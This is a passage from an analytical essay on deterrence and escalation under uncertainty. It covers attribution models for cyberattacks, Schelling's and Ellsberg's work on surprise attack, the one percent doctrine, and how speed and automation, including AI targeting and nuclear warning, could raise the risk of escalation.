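It also matters whose losses count. In the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jeremy Waldron reviewed *Worst-Case Scenarios* by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and objected to measuring losses by what people would pay to avoid them, because the poor can pay less and so their lives count for less. Military decisions have a similar problem, since the people who die in a mistaken strike are often foreigners. A government that counts only its own losses will get a lower F and strike on weaker evidence.

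The threshold also depends on how the opponent would react. Suppose a mistaken strike does 5 units of direct damage and has a 25 percent chance of starting a war that does another 100. Then F is 5 + 25 = 30. If the chance of war rises to 50 percent during a crisis, F becomes 55 and the threshold rises from 75 to 85 percent. An officer can't look up the chance of war in a table, because it depends on what the other government believes and expects to happen next.

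The formula also takes p as fixed, like the chance of rain. But adversaries decide whether to attack partly based on how they expect the defender to respond, so a defender who changes the threshold also changes the number of attacks.

### Deterring several suspects at once

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem mathematically for cyberattacks. The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, which represents all the evidence about whether there was an attack and who carried it out. The signal may be a false alarm, fail to show a real attack, or point to the wrong attacker. The defender then decides whom, if anyone, to retaliate against.

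An attacker gains some benefit x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates. The defender loses K from being attacked, recovers a smaller amount y by retaliating against the guilty party, and loses a net 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent one. Each side knows its own benefit but not the other side's. Here M is y and F is 1 − y, so the defender retaliates when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − y. If y is a quarter, the threshold is again 75 percent.

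A potential attacker compares x with how much attacking would increase its chance of facing retaliation. Only the increase matters, because it might be punished by mistake even if it didn't attack. The more often a defender punishes innocent states, the less reason those states have to refrain from attacking.

The model's main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too. To see why, suppose states A and B each get 1,000 opportunities to attack. Each state has a strong motive in 200 of them, when an attack is worth 1 to it, and a moderate motive in the other 800, when an attack is worth 0.5. The defender detects every attack and has no false alarms, but the evidence points to the wrong state 20 percent of the time. The defender's threshold for acting is 75 percent.

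At first, each state attacks only when its motive is strong. Evidence points to B after 160 of B's attacks and 40 of A's, so B is guilty in 80 percent of these cases and the defender retaliates. The average penalty to B for an attack is therefore 0.8, which is enough to deter B when its motive is moderate. Then A changes and has a strong motive in 400 of its opportunities.

| Stage | Attacks by A | Attacks by B | Evidence points to B | Share of these by B | Retaliation against B |
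|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 200 | 200 | 200 | 80% | Always |
| A attacks more, B has not reacted | 400 | 200 | 240 | 67% | Never |
| B has reacted | 400 | 300 | 320 | 75% | 5 times in 8 |

The second stage can't last, because B can now attack without being punished. B attacks more until there is again a 75 percent chance that it is guilty when the evidence points to it. The defender is then indifferent between retaliating and not. Retaliating five times in eight makes B indifferent between attacking and not, since 0.8 × 5/8 = 0.5. B makes 50 percent more attacks than before, although its motives haven't changed.

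In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky says that if the United States always blames Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran can attack it with impunity. Attackers are also tempted to imitate states with bad reputations, as happened to North Korea at the 2018 Olympics. In the model, attackers whose work is easy to recognise are also imitated more, because a distinctive signature makes a forgery more convincing.

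### When better attribution helps and when it backfires

Baliga and colleagues found that better attribution often strengthens deterrence. Fewer false alarms make each remaining alarm more convincing, so the defender retaliates more readily against real attackers. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender can correctly identify who carried out the additional ones, or if detection improves equally for all attackers and identification gets no worse.

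For deterrence, missing an attack can be better than blaming the wrong state. If the defender in the example failed to notice the attacks for which the evidence pointed to the wrong state, any remaining evidence against B would be genuine, and B would go back to 200 attacks however aggressive A became. But the model leaves out the most common reason to detect intruders, which is to remove them, and few security chiefs would give that up for more reliable evidence about who attacked.

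Detecting more attacks can also weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary case in which Iran defends itself against Israel and Saudi Arabia, again with a 75 percent threshold for retaliating. At first, Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. It attributes the rest of Israel's attacks correctly, but blames Israel for half of the Saudi attacks it detects. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 percent. Evidence pointing to Israel is right 76 percent of the time and evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is always right, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

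Then Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but those it used to miss look Saudi. The effects follow one after another:

1. Evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is now right only 38 percent of the time, so Iran stops acting on it.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation after such evidence and attacks at every opportunity.
3. Many of these additional attacks look Israeli, so evidence pointing to Israel is right only 62 percent of the time, and Iran stops acting on that too.
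4. Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

Iran now detects more attacks than before, suffers more of them and never retaliates.

Seeking more certainty can backfire even with a single suspect. Suppose American analysts see traffic from North Korean servers in 75 percent of North Korean attacks and in 25 percent of periods without one, a likelihood ratio of 3. They then find a snippet of code that only North Korea uses in a third of the attacks that come from those servers. An attack with the snippet is certain to be North Korean. But traffic without the snippet appears in only 50 percent of attacks and still appears in 25 percent of periods without one. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 2, and the United States becomes less willing to retaliate after seeing it. In this example, North Korea's attack rate rises from 25 to 33 percent.

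The United States might still be better off because its retaliation is more accurate, but that depends on how much harm each attack does. The attacker must also know what evidence the defender can recognise. A defender that finds the snippet and keeps the discovery secret can only gain.

No one appears to have tested these predictions against real attacks, which would be difficult because so many culprits are unknown. The model also assumes that defenders apply Bayes' rule correctly, which overconfident officials do not. But the argument about sheltering requires only that defenders be less willing to punish one suspect when another seems more likely to be guilty, as most governments are.

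### Announcing a policy in advance

A defender decides whether to retaliate after the attack has happened, when retaliating can't prevent it. A defender deciding case by case will therefore retaliate too little. A government that can commit itself in advance, for example with a military doctrine its commanders must follow, will also consider the attacks that the threat of retaliation prevents. In the model, every attacker then attacks less often.

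The best announced policy can be harsher after strong evidence but more lenient after weak evidence than what the defender would do without a commitment. Baliga and colleagues give an example with one attacker, in which strong evidence is three times as likely when there is an attack as when there isn't, and weak evidence is equally likely either way. Without a commitment, the attacker uses every opportunity, so there is a 50 percent chance of an attack in each period, and the defender retaliates half the time after either kind of evidence. The best commitment is to retaliate 75 percent of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence, which halves the number of attacks.

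Retaliating after weak evidence would make little sense under this policy, because an attack is now less likely to have caused that evidence. Weak evidence doesn't change the odds, so the probability of guilt after seeing it is 25 percent instead of 50. As deterrence improves, a larger share of alarms are false.

This counts against a proposal by the former White House official Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory. During Solar Sunrise, such a rule would have punished the United Arab Emirates for attacks by teenagers in California and Israel. The model also suggests that the extra threats should target the attackers who are easiest to deter, because their attacks are easy to attribute or because they have a lot to lose, and these may not be the most aggressive attackers. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can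 Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga accepts a very aggressive response once the evidence meets a high standard of proof, but warns against one when the evidence is noisy.

In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it. An uncertain defender may use the milder weapon, which attackers don't fear, where it would have used the harsher one. A jammer can still help deter attacks because it deprives the attacker of what it wanted, and in the model attackers who expect to gain less attack less.

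The result about destructive weapons needs caution because, in the model, the punished state never retaliates. A real government that was wrongly punished might, and the paper mentions this as a question for further work. That risk is the main reason to be careful with a destructive weapon, so the result is a poor argument for threatening a nuclear response to a cyberattack.

### Fear of the other side's fear

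If both sides fear an attack, each may consider striking first in self-defence. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, compares this to a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

The economist Thomas Schelling first analysed this in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper. He wanted to know whether two rational opponents could reason their way into a war like this. In his example, each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A side that attacks by surprise gets 0.5, and its victim gets −0.5. Attacking an opponent who would have held back therefore loses 0.5, and so does holding back against one who attacks. This means a side does better by attacking once it thinks the other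 is more than 50 percent likely to attack.

Suppose each side also has some chance of attacking by accident or out of irrationality, and both know these chances. If each side's chance is 20 percent, neither attacks deliberately. Each can see that the other has no good reason to strike first, so fears about the other's fears don't make an attack more likely. If one side's chance is 80 percent, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, expecting this, attacks too. Either both sides attack deliberately or neither does, and fear doesn't build gradually between them.

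A spiral is possible when both sides rely on imperfect warning systems, which may mistake a seagull for a bomber or fail to recognize a real bomber. A side that becomes more worried about a surprise attack accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer bombers, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its opponent then has good reason to worry and makes the same adjustment.

Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake during a crisis is 2 percent, plus half of the other side's chance. If both start at 2 percent and keep adjusting, their chances rise to 3 percent, then 3.5, and settle at 4. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead, the chances settle at 20 percent. If each adds all of it, the chances keep rising until war is certain. How strongly each side reacts to the other therefore matters more than how nervous they were at the start.

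Fear raises p, so weaker evidence is enough to reach the threshold. It can also lower the threshold. A government that expects war soon anyway has less peace to lose by striking now, so its F is smaller.

Weapons can also lower both sides' thresholds. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) calls the threshold for a nuclear first strike the "critical risk". It depends on how much worse striking first is than peace, and how much worse being struck is than striking first. Suppose that for both the United States and the Soviet Union, peace is worth 0, striking first −30 and being struck −40. Each side would then strike first only if it thought the other was more than 75 percent likely to do so.

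Ellsberg considered what would happen if the United States placed unprotected missiles in Europe. The missiles would do little to deter a planned Soviet attack, because Soviet forces could destroy them at the start, but they would make an American first strike much more damaging. If the Soviet Union's loss from being struck rises from 40 to 90, its threshold falls to 30/90, or 33 percent. If the United States' loss from striking first falls from 30 to 15, its threshold falls to 15/40, or 38 percent. Both governments would then have reason to act on warnings they would previously have ignored, and each would know this about the other.

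Weapons that can survive an attack have the opposite effect. Ellsberg recommended missile submarines and protected missiles, which make striking first less attractive to an opponent without much increasing their owner's ability to do so. If striking first leaves the attacker almost as badly off as being struck would, M is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100 percent.

The two sides could also agree to make their warning systems less sensitive. Schelling thought this would be hard to enforce, because sensitivity depends partly on how long officers will wait to be sure, which an inspector can't see. He suggested that the richer side might do better to pay for improvements to the other's warning system. This would make the richer side safer, because its enemy would be less likely to mistake a seagull for an attack.

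An escalation spiral requires both sides to react. American officers gave Moscow no further cause for alarm during Able Archer 83 because they did not respond to the Soviet alert. They had time to hold back, but an automated system might not give officers that time.

### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, CIA officials told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the 11 September attacks. According to the journalist Ron Suskind in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney replied that if there was a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaida get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...".

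Under the formula, acting on a 1 percent chance is sensible whenever missing a real attack would be more than 99 times as bad as acting on a false alarm. A nuclear explosion in New York would be far more than 99 times as bad as needlessly questioning a few scientists, so even a much smaller chance would have justified questioning them.

Cheney's rule treats a 1 percent chance of attack as a certainty, which rules out a false alarm. F then drops out of the calculation, and any response that prevents some of the damage seems justified. At 1 percent, a response is worthwhile only if the harm it does when mistaken is less than a ninety-ninth of the loss it would prevent. The rule removes that limit, so it could justify a war as well as an interview.

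There are serious arguments for acting early. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, set out the Bush administration's argument that a threat of retaliation can't deter people who are willing to die, and that waiting for proof could mean waiting until a city was destroyed. They also cite the political scientist Peter Feaver, who listed eleven cases between 1949 and 2003 in which a weapons programme turned out to be more advanced than intelligence agencies had thought. The list leaves out the programmes that agencies overestimated, so it is less persuasive than it looks. Dipert (2021) defends preventive war on moral grounds in rare cases and argues that most intuitions against it come from doubts about what a government can know.

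Sunstein rejects the one percent doctrine but, according to City Journal's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, accepts acting to avert the worst case in a few situations where nobody can know its probability. This exception is reasonable for precautions that take little money or effort, but it is a weak argument for a war, since nobody can know the probability of the war's worst consequences either.

Objections to the doctrine are mostly about the harm that acting on it can do. Suppose a government faces 200 separate threats, each with a 1 percent chance of being real. On average, two would be real, so if the government responded to all of them with force, about 198 of its attacks would be mistakes, and some might create new enemies. The rule also contradicts itself, because there may be a 1 percent chance that an invasion will cause the disaster it is meant to prevent, for example by letting terrorists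 loot a weapons store. The government would then have to treat disaster as certain whether it invaded or not, so under the rule it could neither invade nor stay out.

Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration did not respond to every 1 percent threat as if it were certain, and could not have, because nearly anything has a 1 percent chance of happening. It concludes that the doctrine served as an excuse to ignore unwelcome analysis, since officials could choose which threats to apply it to.

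The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how much harm such a mistake can do. Investigators found no weapons of mass destruction. The London Review of Books attributes to the invasion tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths, a civil war, and a long occupation that left the United States unable to use force elsewhere. The doctrine isn't solely to blame, because many officials thought the chance of finding such weapons was far above 1 percent. Stern and Wiener suggest that the shock of missing the September 11 attacks made analysts more likely to overestimate the next threat. They quote a retired Israeli general who noticed the same tendency in Israel after the surprise attack of 1973, when analysts learned that gloomy forecasts were safer for their careers.

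The American and British governments also shifted the burden of proof to Saddam Hussein, who had to show that he had no such weapons. With a 1 percent threshold, that test is extremely demanding. Suppose an analyst starts 80 percent sure that the weapons exist, and that a thorough inspection would find them 90 percent of the time if they did. One inspection that finds nothing lowers the probability to 29 percent, and a second, independent one lowers it to 4 percent. A government with a 1 percent threshold would still invade after both inspections, while one with a 75 percent threshold would decide against it after the first.

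United Nations inspectors were working in Iraq until days before the invasion, so they could have checked further, and nobody had evidence that an Iraqi attack was imminent. Waiting would have had drawbacks, including keeping an army in the desert, but they were small compared with the harm of a mistaken war.

Stern and Wiener note that American environmental regulations must go through a White House review of their costs and benefits, including any new risks they create, while preventive wars and other counterterrorism measures had no equivalent. They propose a similar review for such measures. A government planning a preventive war usually has the weeks or months this would take, but an air-defence crew does not.

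## How speed and automation affect escalation

Speed and automation could make escalation more likely in four ways. People get less time to find out that a warning is false. Governments authorise machines to respond before anyone knows what the machines will be responding to. Automated systems on opposing sides can react to each other too quickly for people to step in. And a force that makes more decisions makes more mistakes, even if each decision is as reliable as before.

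### Less time to check a warning

Many false alarms can be recognized as soon as someone checks them. Suppose each check takes an officer two minutes and exposes 80 percent of false alarms, and the checks are independent. In ten minutes the officer can make five checks, and only 1 false alarm in 3,125 gets through them all. In four minutes the officer can make two, and 1 in 25 gets through. Cutting the time by 60 percent lets through 125 times as many false alarms. Real checks overlap, so the true difference would be smaller, but it could still be large.

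Either the enemy or a commander can set the pace of a conflict. Arab News reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran in 2026, said AI tools let commanders decide "faster than the enemy can react". He said the tools cut work that once took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision about what to shoot and when. His assurance does not specify how long they would have to decide, and at the pace of the campaign's first day, they may not have had long.

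Some targets justify that pace, such as a truck-mounted missile launcher that may be gone in ten minutes. But the school building in Minab would still have been there the next day, and the extra time might have allowed someone to find the note that it was a school.

When one side makes decisions faster, the other also comes under pressure to speed up. Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he recalled Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asking how the United States should respond if competitors hand decisions to machines that decide faster but badly. Scharre fears an arms race in speed, in which armed forces automate decisions they would rather leave to people. He has heard proposals for a speed limit on warfare but doesn't know how one would work.

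### Authority given to machines in advance

People delegate a response in advance by writing a rule, for example that a ship may shoot at any fast object that approaches without a friendly code. When a tracked object meets the conditions, the machine fires without anyone checking whether the rule was meant for that situation.

Air and missile defences have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s. Once the crew of an American warship switches one on, the system finds and shoots down incoming threats by itself. Such automation is hard to avoid when a missile is seconds away. Scharre notes that forces have seldom used these modes in combat, so there is little record of how well they work.

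Automating a rule for retaliation is dangerous because it removes a leader's chance to hold back, as the Cuban missile crisis shows. On 23 October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if an American plane was shot down over Cuba, they would destroy the missile site responsible. Four days later, Soviet officers there shot one down without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot, as *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) recounts. A machine following the rule would have attacked the site, but Kennedy decided to wait. The two governments reached a settlement the next day.

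People can also follow vague orders. Scharre gives the example of a soldier told to use force in self-defence but not to start a war. The soldier may be unsure what that means in practice, but will try to judge it on the spot. Scharre is not confident that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, though he allows that they might.

If the conditions of a retaliation rule are met by mistake once every two years, and officers would recognise 95 percent of those mistakes, a wrongful attack happens about once in 40 years. If the machine acts alone, without the officers' judgement, such an attack happens every two years.

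Governments might still delegate because they fear losing control of their forces. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with an equally strong neighbour. In the second of two scenarios, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. The researchers told some teams that the neighbour could probably hack their nuclear command system and prevent them from launching. They told some teams that their own state could do this to the neighbour.

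Teams that knew of a weakness in their own system were no quicker to use nuclear weapons, and many players said the weakness made them more cautious. But many of these teams gave lower commanders the authority to launch, or planned to automate the launch. One team authorised lower commanders to retaliate for a nuclear attack or a successful hack of the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour that it had done this.

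That plan has some logic, because a neighbour has less to gain from hacking if it believes the threat. But under the plan, a computer fault that resembles a hack could lead a junior commander to start a nuclear war. The faulty chip that sent out false missile counts in 1980 might have had that effect.

### Machines reacting to each other

Scharre calls the third danger a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, an investment fund's program began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. American regulators later reconstructed what happened:

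1. The fund had set its program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. Programs at high-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other.
3. This reselling raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. Other buyers withdrew, and the price fell more than 5 percent in under five minutes.

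In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This could happen without any program malfunctioning. The futures price stopped falling when an automatic safeguard halted trading in the contract for five seconds.

A military version might start with a patrol drone whose radar locks onto an unfamiliar aircraft. The aircraft's software classifies the radar lock as preparation for an attack and jams the radar. The drone's software classifies the jamming as hostile and calls in armed drones, and the other side's air defences fire at them. Although the programs on both sides have followed their rules, each government believes the other started the fighting.

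Faster responses leave people less time to stop an exchange that is escalating. Suppose that each response takes ten seconds and is 20 percent stronger than the act that provoked it. After five minutes, the 30th response is about 237 times as strong as the first act. If officers took an hour over each response, the same sequence would last more than a day, and someone would probably phone the other side before it ended. Speed alone doesn't cause escalation, because if each response were 20 percent weaker than the act that provoked it, the exchange would shrink to almost nothing in the same five minutes.

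Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent of the market's circuit breakers. An exchange can halt trading because buyers and sellers both depend on it, but nobody has that kind of authority over two armies. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices during the 2010 flash crash, which can't be done with a missile strike.

The analogy is limited because drones take time to fly and missile batteries run out of ammunition, so a clash in the air can't grow as fast as a market can move. Scharre himself thought machine-run warfare along a whole front might be several decades away. Cyber operations have no such delays, and AI agents have already attacked practice networks defended by other AI agents. But a flash war in a computer network would probably do less physical harm, unless it reached something like a power grid.

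### More decisions, more errors

An air-defence network that wrongly engages only 1 track in 100,000 sounds very safe. If it handles 2,000 tracks a day, it handles 60,000 in a month, and the expected number of wrong engagements is 60,000 / 100,000 = 0.6. Some months would have two or more, so the chance of at least one is lower than 60 percent. If the errors are independent, it is:

1 − e^(−0.6) ≈ 45 percent

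Over a year, the network would make about seven such mistakes, and its chance of making none would be less than 1 in 1,000.

Better software doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of mistakes. If automation halves the error rate but allows a force to handle ten times as many tracks, the force makes five times as many mistakes. Each pilot is safer on any one flight, but the other government has more incidents to react to.

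Copies of the same software also tend to make the same mistake. If wrong engagements come in threes, the average is still 0.6 a month, but the chance of having any in a given month falls to 18 percent. Such clusters may be worse for escalation, because three aircraft lost within minutes look more like an attack than one aircraft lost every few weeks.

How much damage a mistake does depends on what follows it. If each incident sets off 0.8 others on average, through reprisals or nervous crews, the first leads to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64, and so on. The average total is:

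1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

| Further incidents set off by each one, on average | Average total from one mistake |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

An escalation chain can die out by chance even if each action triggers more than one further action on average. In a simple random model with an average of 1.2, about two-thirds of chains end this way. The rest keep growing until somebody intervenes or runs out of weapons.

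If the network makes 0.6 mistakes a month and each leads to five incidents in total, it causes three incidents a month. Halving its error rate reduces this to 1.5. Keeping the same error rate but reducing the average number of further incidents each incident triggers from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces it to 1.2, so calmer reactions can help more than better software. Nobody has measured this average in a real crisis, and it probably rises as a crisis gets worse.

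### Using automation to gain time

Faster machines can also give people more time. If software had immediately flagged the drone approaching Tower 22, the outpost in Jordan, the soldiers could have had most of four minutes to reach shelter. The United States responded to the three deaths there by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, so an earlier warning might also have prevented some escalation.

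Scharre makes the same argument about nuclear warning, where automation could collect and check sensor data sooner, giving leaders better information and more time to consider it. The benefit depends on how commanders use the time. If software cuts the work on a target from an hour to five minutes, a commander can spend the other 55 minutes checking that target or approve eleven more. In the Iran war, commanders seem to have used much of the time saved to hit more targets.

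### Losing a drone instead of a crew

Automation may also reduce escalation by keeping people out of danger. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did nothing visible in response. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested whether people respond differently to the loss of an aircraft when it had a crew. He ran seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience. In each game, a team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three learned that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died.

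All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance of the three strike proposals coming from those three teams would be 1 in 35. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force.

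The games compared the loss of a drone with the loss of a crewed aircraft and four lives, so they couldn't show whether the deaths or the type of aircraft mattered more. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when rescuers had saved the pilot.

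If drones are safer to lose, governments will probably risk them more often. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were also more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* describes his 2025 book, which warns of this "moral hazard". For example, if crewed flights led to ten shootdowns a year and 10 percent of those led to retaliatory strikes, there would be one round of strikes a year. If drones led to 100 shootdowns and only 2 percent led to strikes, there would be two.

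The drones in Lin-Greenberg's studies had human pilots on the ground, and he leaves open what will happen as drones become more autonomous. His main finding should still hold, because it depends on nobody being aboard. But his teams had half an hour to discuss a strike and decide against it. An armed escort that automatically returned fire would leave no time for that discussion, and if it killed someone, the other side would have a human death to respond to.

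### Why hacking has seldom led to force

Cyber operations are already fast and partly automated, yet governments have rarely responded to them with armed force. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) identifies only two cases. The United States killed Islamic State hackers with drone strikes in 2015, and Israel bombed Hamas hackers in 2019. Both groups were already fighting the state that struck them and could do little to escalate further.

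Borghard and Lonergan attribute this restraint to the limits of hacking as a weapon. A government that wants to hit back may not have access to the right network, and getting it can take a long time. Many tools work only against particular systems. WannaCry, for example, damaged computers running an old version of Windows but not more up-to-date ones. Tools also stop working when defenders patch the flaws they exploit, and the general in charge of US Cyber Command said in 2019 that its tools rarely lasted six months. A government that uses a tool can also lose the access it was using to spy. And most cyberattacks do too little damage to make bombing seem a reasonable reply.

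In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), published by the Cato Institute, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined cyber operations from 2000 to 2016. They found that aggressive attacks were rare and that attacks neither provoked nor deterred further ones. They have also argued that hacking can give leaders a way out of a crisis because it lets them respond without killing anyone.

They tested this with 400 people, more than half of them students, who read about a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. Among participants who saw no sign of hacking by the rival, 57 percent of those who could use hacking themselves initially wanted to de-escalate, compared with 28 percent of those who could not. Only 20 of the 400 wanted to escalate. *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (2024), a newer wargame study by Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, makes the same case. The Institute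 for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, objected that an earlier brief by Jensen and Valeriano extrapolated from its evidence when it claimed that hacking de-escalates crises.

Real cases are hard to interpret. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States retaliated with a cyberattack instead of airstrikes. This fits the theory that cyberattacks let states retaliate without escalating, but also the theory that states don't go to war over the loss of a drone.

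### Does the cyber record still apply in 2026?

AI has weakened several of the reasons for restraint. Gaining access to a network no longer always takes months. The FBI has described AI-run intrusions that gained administrator-like powers in under three hours. An attacker whose AI can quickly write a new tool also has less reason to save its old one for later. But fast access to an ordinary office network doesn't show that an attacker could get into a well-protected power station as quickly. Most intrusions also still do too little damage to justify a military response, which was probably always the strongest reason for restraint.

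More operations could lead to war even if each one is no more likely to do so than before. Suppose the record holds 300 operations between states over 17 years, and none led to force. By the rule of thumb used earlier for missile warnings, the chance that any one operation leads to force could still be as high as 1 percent. With that chance, the old pace of about 18 operations a year would produce one military response every five or six years on average, while 3,000 operations a year would produce about 30 responses annually. The true chance may be far lower, but the record is too short to show it.

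Most of the record also comes from periods when war was not imminent. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that restraint could give way to escalation in an acute crisis. Hacking works best as a surprise, so a government that expects war has a reason to use it early. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) considers a crisis between the United States and China in which one side finds intruders in its networks and can't tell whether they are spying or preparing an attack. That side might then use force first.

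The nuclear wargame gives some support to these worries. Of the teams that could hack the neighbour's nuclear command and whose own command could not be hacked, 45 percent used the hack in the milder scenario and 82 percent in the more severe one. In the severe scenario, 21 percent of these teams used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 percent of the teams that could both hack and be hacked, and none of the teams that could not hack. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because a team that thinks it has disabled the enemy's missiles is more tempted to attack them.

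These percentages represent only a handful of teams, and the researchers deliberately made the hack more powerful than a real one was likely to be. Still, many players chose it because they thought it less escalatory than other options. That may be true of hacking a ministry's email, but a government that suddenly loses contact with its missiles could easily think a nuclear attack has begun.

### What exercises have found about AI

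*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020), a RAND report, describes one of the first exercises on how speed and automation affect escalation. In this wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signaled resolve by giving the machines more or less autonomy. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

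It is a real problem if a government pulls its ships back 20 miles to show restraint and the other side's software only records a new position. But RAND described its wargame study as exploratory, and a wargame's designers decide how fast its machines act and how much risk they take. The game showed that speed could lead to escalation, but it didn't measure how often that would happen.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a later set of crisis simulations, run in early 2023, that randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. What they knew had no observable effect on their strategy, and players generally combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. The simulations tested how people react to the idea of a rival with AI, not how two sides' machines would interact.

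In 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* reported a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist that used expert interviews, a workshop and imagined scenarios. Participants considered a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and ranked possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They thought it politically unacceptable to use a nuclear explosion to disable the drones' electronics.

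The study found that what a weapon hits, how much it damages and how many people it kills matter more than whether it uses AI. This seems right and fits Lin-Greenberg's results, since his teams also reacted mainly to deaths. But the workshop's participants knew what had happened, and a government in a fast-moving crisis may not. The Atlantic Council also found that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for error and miscalculation. It warned that when a complex AI system fails, people may struggle to tell foreign interference from an ordinary failure.

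AI may not much change F and M, the losses from a false alarm and a missed attack, so the decision threshold may stay about the same. But it could mislead leaders about p, the probability that they are under attack. A software fault could push their estimate of p over the threshold, even if the threshold hasn't changed.

### Nuclear warning

Leaders have less time to respond to a warning of nuclear attack than to make any other decision of that size. The United States and Russia keep missiles ready to launch within minutes so that they can fire them before incoming warheads destroy them. President Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025), a paper from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, considers this launch-on-warning posture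 especially vulnerable to errors that AI makes worse.

Suppose a missile launched from another country takes roughly 30 minutes to arrive. Detecting and assessing it takes 6 minutes, reaching the leader and advisers takes 4, and sending the order and launching a response takes 7. That leaves the leader 13 minutes to decide. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine and arrives in 15 minutes, the same steps take 2 minutes longer than the flight, leaving no time for a decision.

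Automation that cut detection and assessment to 1 minute would leave 18 minutes in the first case and 3 in the second. This extra time is the best argument for using automation in nuclear warning. The argument is much weaker if the faster assessment is also less reliable, because a leader with 3 minutes can do little to check it. The officers on duty in 1979 and 1983 could weigh the alarm against other sensors or their own doubts, but a leader who sees only a finished assessment may have neither.

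AI outside nuclear forces can also affect nuclear decisions. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional missiles, so an enemy might use AI to hack them for an advantage in a conventional war. The United States could mistake this for an attempt to blind it before a nuclear strike. AI could help a state find an enemy's mobile missile launchers and submarines, and the enemy might fire its nuclear weapons first if it feared losing them. Chernavskikh and Palayer think large arsenals will stay fairly safe in the near term, but smaller ones, such as Pakistan's or North Korea's, may become more vulnerable.

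Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drone attacks among the conditions for possible nuclear use, but Russia did not respond to these strikes with nuclear weapons. This suggests that Russia's real threshold is higher than its doctrine implies, though the strikes left most of its nuclear forces intact.

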